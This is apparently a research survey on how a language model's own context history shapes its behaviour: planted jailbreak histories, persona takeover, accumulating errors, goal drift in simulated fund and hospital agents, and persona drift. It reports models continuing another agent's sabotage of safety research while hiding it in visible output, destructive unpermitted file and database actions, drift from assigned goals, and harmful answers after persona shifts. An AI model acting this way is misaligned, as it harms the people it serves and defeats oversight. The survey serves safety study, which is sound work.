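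Chen and colleagues interpret the movement as a temporary version of fine-tuning, in which reading an example has roughly the effect of a small training step on it. Their derivation uses an approximation that holds only for small steps. The movement on the map could also mean that the model gradually stops recognizing the request as harmful. Such a model would give the same bad answer as one playing a villain, but it might behave well on a request it still recognized as harmful. Because the map shows only the directions that best separate the two kinds of request, it would probably miss a change of persona in some other direction.

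Some developers have since made their best models much harder to jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Claude and GPT models also resisted Rodríguez Salgado's planted histories better than Gemini did.

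However, the search covered jailbreaks in general, so it provides little evidence about how these models respond to a long history. A model could also pass it and still give bad answers more often as the number of planted examples rises. For example, GPT-5.4's 47% after twelve examples would fall well below the 75% threshold.

### How suddenly a persona takes over

Bigelow and colleagues used planted examples to bring out particular personalities. Their three main question sets cover the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Each set has 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer yes to half and no to the rest, so a model can't match it by always giving the same answer. Two more sets cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Post-training tends to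 suppress these views, although they aren't necessarily harmful.

Bigelow and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions answered in character as a persona, then measured the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" on a new question. The first examples changed these probabilities little. With more examples, the probability of the persona's answer rose quickly through 50%, then levelled off. They ran further checks on Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

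They then fitted their Bayesian formula to these curves and to others recorded while they steered the model's internal activity. Across the five question sets, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 on data left out of the fitting. This is a very close fit, but they chose the left-out data by steering strength. The result therefore shows that the formula can predict the curve at a new strength for a persona and model it has already been fitted to, but not that it can predict in advance how many examples a different persona would need.

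The formula produces the same sharp turn from evidence that builds up smoothly, so the sudden change does not require an internal switch. Bigelow and colleagues picked question sets that models learn fast enough to show the whole curve within 128 examples, so other behaviors could need many more examples to complete the curve, or never complete it.

The most useful finding about the feedback loop is that amplification stops once the persona is established. Until then, each additional answer in character makes the next one more likely. The experiments also measured only mild behavior. The questionnaire records whether a model says it would endorse a manipulative statement, but gives it no opportunity to manipulate anyone.

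### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment by using a task that doesn't involve misconduct. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the user supplies a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57.

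Almost all the models Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right nearly every time. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this part of the study, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This drop came from new mistakes, because the researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, and so did not count an old mistake again when the model carried it forward.

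The decline could be due to the growing context or to the growing number of visible mistakes. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the fraction that were wrong, starting from zero, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The number of earlier turns was always the same, so any difference in accuracy between conditions had to come from the content of the answers.

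Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Length affected larger models less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. But their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose.

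Sinha and colleagues think increasing model size doesn't help because larger models are better at predicting how a text will continue, and a long list of wrong sums will most likely continue with another wrong sum. They describe the change as a drift towards a personality that makes errors. "Personality" may be too strong a word, because a model could learn from the list that the answers in this text are unreliable without representing a careless person.

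When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a perfect one. They offer two explanations. Thinking models are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing the task and may weaken their habit of continuing whatever pattern the context contains. Alternatively, the models may have been protected because the software deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so they approached each new turn more independently. Their thinking did not refer to earlier answers, so they were presumably working out the total again from the list of words.

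Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working still became less accurate as planted errors increased, so written reasoning isn't always enough. We can't tell from this result which of the two explanations is right, because the Gemma3 models lacked the special training and also had their old working left in the context. It had to stay there because the models stopped reasoning when it was removed.

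An agent such as Codex keeps its old thinking in the context. If reinforcement learning provides the protection, such an agent should still be protected. If the protection depends on deleting old thinking, the agent may be more exposed than the Qwen3 result suggests, since it would reread its earlier justifications along with its earlier actions. Running the same thinking models on the same task with their old thinking left in place would test this. An agent also can't always rework its answer from the original data, as a model can when all the words are still in its context.

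Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic work by reading annotated logs of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These estimates are judgments based on finished logs, which cannot show whether the first mistake caused the later ones or the task's difficulty caused them all.

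### Which part of the task goes wrong

Sinha and colleagues found that models did the lookup alone or the addition alone almost perfectly over long runs. Accuracy slowly fell when models had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly. The full task, which combined the running total with the lookup, was the hardest.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) separated the parts of a similar task within a single run. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records in a ledger. For each record, it had to either increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before. Its answers, including the wrong ones, went back into its context.

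The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and copying and adding showed no clear decline. But errors in spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Some were failures to recognize codes from 150 or more steps earlier, and others were false alarms about new codes. When Serval counted only the steps up to each run's first mistake of any kind, this error rate still rose in the second half. There were only five such errors in the second half on each of the two machines, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a model can get worse over a long run even when it has no earlier mistakes of its own to read.

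Around step 100, Serval next changed the counter in one of the model's own answers to a number ten too high and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps.

After the planted mistake, the model added one correctly every time, so every later step would count as right under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. The false value persisted but led to no new mistakes. The instructions also told the model to keep a running count, and continuing from the last number is a reasonable way to follow them.

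A final experiment came closer to testing recovery. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, which made the counter go wrong in most runs, and then gave one correct reminder after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, five never returned to the right count, four recovered and stayed right, four recovered but later relapsed, one recovered only briefly, and another ended too soon to judge. One correction was often not enough, but the irrelevant text that caused the errors still came before every message, so the failures to recover are not evidence of entrenchment.

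### When the model writes the history

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) accepts planted histories as support for causal claims. But a model that refuses almost every harmful request when no history is planted will seldom produce a first bad answer, let alone 256 in a row. Its context will contain its refusals instead.

A few studies use histories that models wrote themselves. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had a model play the controller in 36-turn radio exchanges. The context contained either the model's own earlier replies or the real controller's. Under one overly detailed prompt, a bare acknowledgment from the model made another more likely, and its replies got worse within ten turns and never recovered. In one exchange, it answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a handover that it carried out correctly when the real controller's replies were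 restored. Under less detailed prompts, the two kinds of history gave indistinguishable results.

This loop started without any planted bad answers, and whether it occurred depended on the wording of the instructions. The behavior was lazy rather than misaligned. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of the lapses, because the real controller's words contained details, such as wind and pressure readings, that the model's own replies lacked.

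*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) instead replayed recorded conversations with the user's messages intact and the model's earlier replies replaced by neutral text. Average scores rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but scores on one type of task rose by 0.223, while coding scores fell by 0.133. The effect remained when the replacement text was as long as the original. A model's earlier output therefore does influence what it does next.

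*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs of the same model on the same task, in which a tool call that deviated from the usual path was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would also deviate. This carryover appeared in runs that no one had tampered with, but a wrong turn also changes the agent's situation, which may by itself make the next step harder.

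The running-sum experiment avoids this problem because nothing exists outside the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a bad record from the effect of a bad situation. In the billing agent's case, the record and the situation can change separately. If someone deleted the skipped test from the agent's history but left it skipped in the code, the agent would lose the one record that might have led it to go back and fix the problem.

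## Agents that take over a task already going wrong

An agent that takes over a half-finished job inherits what its predecessor wrote and did, including any effects on files, money or patients. It must then either carry on in the same way or correct course. Researchers have tested this with simulated jobs in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal (*goal drift*), and with AI research projects that a predecessor has begun to sabotage.

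### A fund manager with two possible goals

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives news, share prices and a budget, then buys and sells stocks. Its instructions set one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owns. Every stock suits one goal or the other, so the trades show which goal the agent is pursuing, regardless of what it writes about its intentions.

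Arike and colleagues score drift against a baseline run, in which the same model pursues the same goal without interference:

**drift through action = share of budget invested in line with the goal (baseline) − the same share (test run)**

**drift through inaction = share of final portfolio that suits the other goal (test run) − the same share (baseline)**

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift through action is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero.

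In one experiment, news articles and emails from investors pushed the agent towards a competing goal without ordering it to change. When the instructions simply stated a profit goal, action scores ended between 0.51 and 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely. Because the pressure continued throughout, these results are weak evidence about the effect of the agent's own history.

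The agent's history matters more in Arike and colleagues' *goal-switching* experiment. The agent's real goal is to minimize emissions, but its instructions tell it to pursue profit first, until the fund reaches $5 billion in assets. The agent must then notice that this has happened, start buying clean stocks and sell the dirty ones. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 quarters. They used prompting and resampling to ensure that each agent finished that phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in profitable stocks, then scored the next ten quarters.

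All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, and showed very little drift through inaction even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, more drift came from failing to sell the old stocks than from buying the wrong new ones. In the hardest version, which added pressure from investors, Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end what its goal was. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, and Sonnet never did.

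This looks a little like entrenchment, because the agent keeps chasing profit after the reason for it has gone, and the longer it has done so, the less likely it is to switch back fully. But until the switch, the agent was following its instructions, so its history contained no misconduct. A longer profit phase also left the instructions further back in the context.

### What the agents were copying

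Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift by replacing the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower, with one exception. This is evidence against distance as the cause, but a repeated token may be easy to ignore. Dozens of quarters of real trading updates could be more distracting, as competing statements were in Liu's lookup experiments.

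Arike and colleagues next kept the incoming messages but replaced all of the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random characters. An agent that copied this pattern would be unable to trade and would get the maximum drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies and tended to be higher for models that had drifted more in the original experiment. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they match the pattern of their earlier turns, but they call this evidence "only suggestive" because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The experiment also tested whether agents copy a broken format, which is very different from adopting a goal.

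Finally, they had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue each other's profit phases. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better after Sonnet's history than after its own, while Sonnet drifted through action for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, and Sonnet still did much better than GPT-4o mini with either history, so the history seems to matter, but less than the model.

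The same copying can also keep an agent working toward its goal. An agent that faces only pressure can do this by repeating what it did in its first few quarters. This may be why firm instructions worked so well in that experiment and less well when the agent had to change direction.

### Taking over from a weaker model

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, returned to the same fund with GPT-4o-mini and five newer models, two of which they ran both with and without thinking. They changed the drift score so that an agent could recover:

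**drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total budget**

An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks scores 0.2, and its score returns to zero if it moves the rest into them too. Menon and colleagues also made the instructions more explicit, telling the agent to apply its goal to existing investments as well as new money.

When the goal was profit and the pressure favored the environment, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model showed little or no drift over 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model spend ten more quarters continuing a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally moved further from the goal, as GPT-4o-mini had. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it fully. Only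 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully.

The same models had resisted the same kind of pressure for 30 quarters when their history contained no drift, so neither pressure nor length can easily explain why some of them drifted after taking over. But besides the earlier agent's outputs, the new model inherited a portfolio of environmental stocks and a series of messages praising the fund's new direction, which the simulation sends once an agent drifts. In one reply after taking over, Qwen3-235B cited both an inherited holding and the fund's growing reputation for sustainability. A rerun without the praise, or with the same conversation but without the inherited stocks, would show how much each contributes. Every model inherited the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the results may partly reflect that run's peculiarities.

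The rising scores are not evidence of amplification, because each score covers the whole portfolio. An agent that keeps putting new money into the wrong stocks can have a higher drift score each quarter without behaving any worse.

In a goal-switching version, GPT-4o-mini completed a temporary environmental phase of 16 or 32 quarters, continued for ten more quarters when it should have been pursuing profit, and then handed over the task. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking consistently got back to zero after the 16-quarter phase, and only GPT-5.1 did after the 32-quarter phase. Most of the other models correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested each new budget accordingly, but did not sell the old environmental stocks.

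One transcript, from a run without a takeover, shows how this can happen. Qwen3-235B described two environmental holdings as severe underperformers and good candidates for sale. It then kept them, saying it had no explicit order to sell, although its instructions were to use all available funds.

The billing agent would be doing something similar if it fixed every new test honestly but never went back to the one it had skipped. Menon and colleagues reasonably count this as drift, but an agent that fails to undo old decisions has not necessarily taken on a character that pursues the wrong goal. Some of the failures depended on how the instructions were worded. After the first kind of takeover, GPT-5-mini did not recover fully with the original instructions, but it consistently did when the instructions mentioned existing investments.

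A general tendency to follow instructions doesn't explain the pattern either. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) set one goal and a user's message set the other, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models, which often drifted less than Qwen3-235B in the other tests, usually obeyed the user.

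### When the history is the model's own

Menon and colleagues' *goal-reversal* test comes closer to the loop, because the same model runs the fund throughout. For the first 15 quarters, the system prompt tells the model to maximize profit. They then rewrite the prompt to tell it to minimize emissions, without adding a message to announce the change. At quarter 16, the model reads 15 quarters of trades it actually made, all of which now appear to break its instructions. The outside pressure also reverses, favoring profit for the last ten quarters.

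Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with thinking switched goals in most runs, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once. Menon and colleagues counted a run as a switch if its average drift from the profit goal exceeded 0.8 over the last ten quarters. The cutoff hardly mattered, because the models almost always followed one goal or the other completely.

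In one run without thinking, Sonnet failed to switch. It ranked the available stocks by growth and split its whole budget between the top two. In a successful run with thinking, it accepted the bad trades as its own, writing "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", but still began to correct them by changing the portfolio.

Menon and colleagues used the same version of Sonnet 4.5 in both conditions and told every agent to reason out loud before deciding, so neither different training nor visible reasoning can explain the gap. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar difference between thinking and written working in their running-sum experiment. But Gemini 2.5 Flash switched without thinking, so thinking isn't always necessary.

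The other two models may have kept the old goal because they didn't notice the new prompt, or because they noticed it but gave more weight to the 15 quarters of trades. The lack of mixed strategies fits either explanation, because Bigelow and colleagues' formula also predicts a sudden change once the evidence for one persona outweighs the evidence for the other. Asking each model to state its goal at quarter 16 would be an easy way to find out more.

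The pressure for profit could also explain part of the failure. When Menon and colleagues tested the newer models under pressure with a clean history, they used only the profit goal, so that test doesn't show whether Qwen3-235B and Sonnet would have kept pursuing an emissions goal from the start.

Menon and colleagues expected a model's own history to influence it more than another model's, since earlier research suggests that models can recognize and favor their own outputs. They did not repeat the same test with another model's history, so their result does not show whether this is true. If anything, the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking suggest the opposite, because it adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift but abandoned its own course as soon as the instructions changed. But the instructions did not change in the takeover test, so the model had no new goal to switch to.

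The goal-reversal test is good evidence that a model reading its own words can continue a course of action after the instruction that justified it has ended. But the model had done nothing wrong during the first 15 quarters, so a model that behaves this way could still drop a course it had taken against its instructions.

### The emergency room

Menon and colleagues repeated the takeovers in a simulated hospital, where the agent sets the order of a queue of emergency patients. Its instructions are to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition. Deaths among waiting patients, threats of bad publicity and warnings of criminal charges pressure the agent to put the sickest first instead. The drift score is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the maximum possible number of such pairs.

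Inherited drift was much weaker in the hospital than in the trading fund. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed much lasting drift. In the goal-switching version, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking failed to recover completely. This was not simply because the hospital made it easier to keep to a goal, since the newer models were slightly less steady there than in the trading fund when they started with a clean history.

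Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, with fewer tools and less doubt about what to do. They also suggest that the models may have their own leanings about insurance and medical need. Another possible reason is that old mistakes disappear from the queue as doctors see patients, while a bad investment stays in the portfolio until somebody sells it. If so, some of the inherited drift in the trading fund came from the inherited portfolio rather than the inherited text.

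In both settings, agents that drift usually move towards something many people would approve of, such as cleaner companies or treatment for the sickest patients. Arike and colleagues noticed while designing their experiments that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. These experiments therefore show how well agents keep to an assigned goal, but an agent that drifts has not necessarily taken on a harmful character.

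### Continuing another model's sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied clear misconduct in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The models work as research agents inside an AI company. The 297 scenarios vary in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it threatens the tested model's continued operation. The agent carries out a whole task without human involvement, and then another model and human reviewers look for sabotage.

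The Institute tested four Claude models from Anthropic and found no case in which a model started sabotage unprompted. The grading model flagged some runs, but people who checked them attributed the flags to grading errors. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), every flagged run that reviewers checked was also a false alarm.

The Institute then ran a *continuation evaluation*, which tests what a model does when given a half-finished misaligned trajectory. A separate model wrote realistic trajectories in which an agent had begun to sabotage safety research. The Institute cut them off at various points and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work. A good response would point out the damage and repair it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

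Some of the planted histories included the supposed agent's private reasoning about the sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued such a history, it discussed sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its visible output. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Institute doesn't know why. Mythos Preview may have been copying the secrecy in the history, but the other two models rarely did so, so this copying isn't automatic.

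This matters for a loop because an agent that hides its misconduct is less likely to receive the correction that would end it. A user would probably correct a billing agent that admitted skipping a second test, but the agent could continue if it put a false entry in its log instead.

### Results for newer models

The Institute has since repeated the evaluation on newer Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, reports a rate of 14% for Mythos 5, the highest so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports active sabotage in two of 1,482 samples, the lowest rate for any model that continued at all.

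| Model | First evaluation | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not included |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | not included |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | not included | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | not included | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | not included | 0.1% |

The rate at which Mythos Preview continued the sabotage fell from 7% to about 2% between the two evaluations, while Opus 4.7's rate rose slightly. The Institute had replaced its pre-release versions of these models with the final ones and had made the scenarios more realistic. Either change could be responsible, so comparing models within one evaluation is safer than comparing them across the two. Within a single evaluation, Mythos 5 was about eight times as likely as Mythos Preview to continue the sabotage, and about a hundred times as likely as Opus 5.

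Anthropic's own testing also found that Mythos 5 is more easily led by planted turns. In a broad audit, an investigator model inserted harmful replies in the tested model's name. Mythos 5 then behaved worse than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8, and about as badly as the older Sonnet 4.6. But the problem doesn't simply grow with capability, since the later Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on some capability tests. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists no continuation evaluation by the Institute, so it is unclear whether that model behaves as Mythos 5 did.

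In the June results, Mythos 5's reasoning and output conflicted in 69% of the cases where it continued a history that included reasoning about sabotage, close to Mythos Preview's 68% in the same evaluation. The figures for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, 15% and 0%, probably come from only a few cases, because those models rarely continued the sabotage.

The Institute gives reasons these rates might matter even though no model started any sabotage. An agent could begin to misbehave in real use because a user's intentions become clear only later, because small misdeeds grow into larger ones, or because something in the context brings out a different persona. A model that tends to continue sabotage would then be more likely to keep misbehaving. A company that uses several models might also hand one model's trajectory to another, giving the second model far more than a misaligned note from its predecessor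 would. Models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but the Institute doesn't know whether they are.

Even the highest rate, one in seven for Mythos 5, is well short of entrenchment. If a few steps of sabotage were enough to install a lasting misaligned persona, the model would have continued the sabotage in most cases. The other cases may not all be recoveries, because the rate counts only active sabotage. An agent could, for example, work honestly from then on without mentioning the damage already done.

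The published rates also combine trajectories cut at different points. If models continue sabotage more often after a longer record of it, that would be evidence of amplification, but a single rate for each model can't show whether they do. To test for entrenchment, the Institute would have to run the continuations for much longer and record how many return to honest work at each stage.

### Does the model know that the history is not its own?

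A model might stop the sabotage only because it can tell that somebody else wrote the history, or because it suspects a test. It could then behave worse in a real run, where it would have committed the earlier misconduct itself.

A model may behave well because it suspects a test, and this is hard to rule out. The Institute found that all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, models often cited the high stakes as a sign of a test, and high stakes are difficult to remove from a test about sabotaging safety research. In the July continuation evaluation, Opus 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2.8% of cases, far too few to explain its near-perfect record unless it often suspected a test without writing so.

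*Prefill awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish text it produced from text that others inserted or edited. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first measured it with harmless preferences, such as whether the model favors independent or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the opposite choice. They measured *resistance* by recording whether the model returned to its usual answer, and *detection* by asking it whether any of its earlier text had come from somebody else.

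Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where in the conversation they appeared, and never flagged its own text as inserted. Resistance was often more common than detection. When the inserted text was in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the insertions but resisted, by moving away from the planted answer, in 49% of cases. Across all the models, how well a model detected insertions was almost uncorrelated with how often it resisted them.

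Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had reworded it, but they resisted it about as often. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's usual preference. A model can therefore return to its normal behavior because the text conflicts with its preferences, even if it doesn't detect that someone else wrote the text.

Wang and colleagues then asked the detection question in continuation evaluations similar to the Institute's. After each model had continued a planted misaligned trajectory, they asked it whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered no for 88% of the trajectories, and GPT-5.2 also often answered no.

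Opus 4.5 seems to spot planted histories most of the time, but there was no genuine misconduct to compare them with, because Wang and colleagues could not readily get the models to produce seriously misaligned trajectories of their own. A model that disowned every record of bad behavior, including records of what it had really done, would also correctly reject the planted ones.

Other results suggest this could be part of the explanation. When shown transcripts of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always denied being the author, even for most of its own successful repairs. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the repair had succeeded. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue. Its answers changed substantially when Wang and colleagues removed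 the tags.

The Institute reached a different conclusion about its own evaluation. In the full report of the same title, Kirk, Souly and colleagues write that prefill awareness "remains low across all models". Kirk and Souly are also among Wang's co-authors, and the two groups' results may be compatible.

They tested different models, and Opus 4.5, which produced the 88%, was not one of the Institute's four. The Institute also ran its models inside Claude Code, a real coding tool, and refined its sabotage trajectories over several rounds to make them realistic, which may have removed some of the clues in style and formatting that Wang and colleagues found important.

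The wording of the question could matter even more. Opus 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning rose from about 35% to 95% with the most helpful prompt. But when Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never objected to the replaced reply, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Counting spontaneous objections will therefore show little prefill awareness in a model that could recognize many insertions if asked. Models in a continuation evaluation aren't asked whether anything was inserted, so the 88% probably overstates how often recognition affects what they do.

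Prefill awareness is therefore a weaker objection to the low continuation rates than the 88% figure suggests, though it still has some force. A model could recognize a planted history and act on that without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues also showed that resistance doesn't depend on detection for harmless preferences, but they didn't show this for sabotage.

A model may also be worse at resisting its own misconduct than misconduct planted in its context. If it misbehaved because the situation made misconduct attractive, the act fits its inclinations in that situation, so it may not correct the act. A bad act that resulted from an unlikely token, however, still conflicts with the model's usual preferences, and the model has as much reason to reject it as a planted one.

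Anthropic collected real internal coding sessions in which Claude models took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or altering live databases. It cut each session just before the destructive step and had several models continue for up to eight actions. In earlier experiments of this kind, models were more likely to act destructively when they continued their own sessions.

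Anthropic attributes this result to selection rather than to any special influence of a model's own words. Each session was in the collection because a particular model had already misbehaved at that point, so the same model was likely to do so again. Heckman called this spurious state dependence, where a lasting tendency looks like an effect of past behavior. Anthropic averaged its results over sessions from several models to reduce the bias.

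Anthropic cut the sessions before the destructive step, so the models never saw that step in their own transcripts. Its researchers could measure how a model responds to its own genuine misconduct by cutting the same sessions just after the step and comparing them with reruns in which the same model happened not to take it. They would first have to restore whatever the step had changed, as with the billing agent's skipped test.

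## Persona drift in long conversations and coding sessions

In a long conversation a model writes its own side of the exchange, so researchers can watch for persona drift without planting outputs in its history. Evidence that a model has drifted from the Assistant persona is not yet evidence that it has become misaligned. A coding assistant that starts naming its favorite programming language has left the Assistant's usual manner without harming anyone, while the billing agent could falsify its log in a polite and professional tone.

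### Fading attention to the system prompt

*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the other speaker's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer, for the French prompt by estimating how much of it was French. The researchers wrote 100 such system prompts and averaged the results over 200 random pairings.

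Llama 2 70B followed its prompt less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow the other speaker's prompt, which it had never seen, by picking up the style of that speaker's messages. GPT-3.5 held its persona better but lost about 10%. The decline also appeared when the other speaker had no special prompt.

These personas came from instructions, so a model that lost one was not necessarily drifting from the Assistant persona. For example, one of the 100 prompts told the model to insult the user, and losing that persona would be an improvement.

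Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention decay*. To compute the next token, a model's attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. The researchers tracked how much of this total went to the system prompt:

**attention to the system prompt = sum of the weights on the system prompt's tokens**

In a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, this share stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If length alone diluted the prompt, the share should also have fallen steadily during each reply. Li and colleagues propose a simplified mathematical explanation in which the text a chatbot generates stays in the same narrow region of its internal space as the prompt, while a user's words can fall anywhere and push the conversation out of that region. This explanation omits large parts of a real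 network and treats the user's words as random. If it is roughly right, the user's messages weaken the prompt's influence and the model's own replies barely affect it, so self-conditioning can explain little of this kind of drift.

Artificially increasing the model's attention to the prompt slowed the drift, which is some evidence that attention decay helps cause it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still describes this explanation as a hypothesis.

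### Finding the Assistant inside a model

Attention decay can explain why a model forgets an instruction, but most of the Assistant's character comes from post-training rather than from instructions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultants and teachers to ghosts and sea monsters, and answer the same 240 questions in every role under five different prompts. After discarding out-of-character responses, they averaged the model's activity over the rest to get a vector for each role.

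In all three models, the dimension along which the roles varied most had fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's default persona lay almost at the second end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined a direction, the *Assistant Axis*, as

**average activity when answering as the Assistant − average activity when fully playing other roles**

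A reply's position on the axis is how far the model's internal activity extends in this direction as it writes the reply. When the researchers pushed that activity away from the Assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily, and Qwen sometimes invented a birthplace and years of work experience. When they pushed it toward the Assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a villainous persona.

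To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user. For each of four domains (coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI), they invented five users with twenty topics each. This gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the set with three different models as the user.

The tested models drifted slightly during coding and writing but stayed within the normal range of the Assistant persona. They moved much further away in therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user. Requests for practical instructions, technical explanations or edits kept them near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular author's voice pulled them away. The tested models had no system prompt in these conversations, so the drift cannot come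 from fading attention to one.

### Harmful answers after drift

Lu and colleagues next checked whether a model far from the Assistant end is more likely to give harmful answers. In the first turn of a conversation, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an innocent question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on running a successful ransomware attack. Models gave more harmful answers in the second turn when their first reply had been further from the Assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. First replies close to the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers.

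Correlations of this size mean that position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much also depends on which character the model is playing. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful. The axis can therefore show that a model has moved away from the Assistant persona without showing which persona it has adopted.

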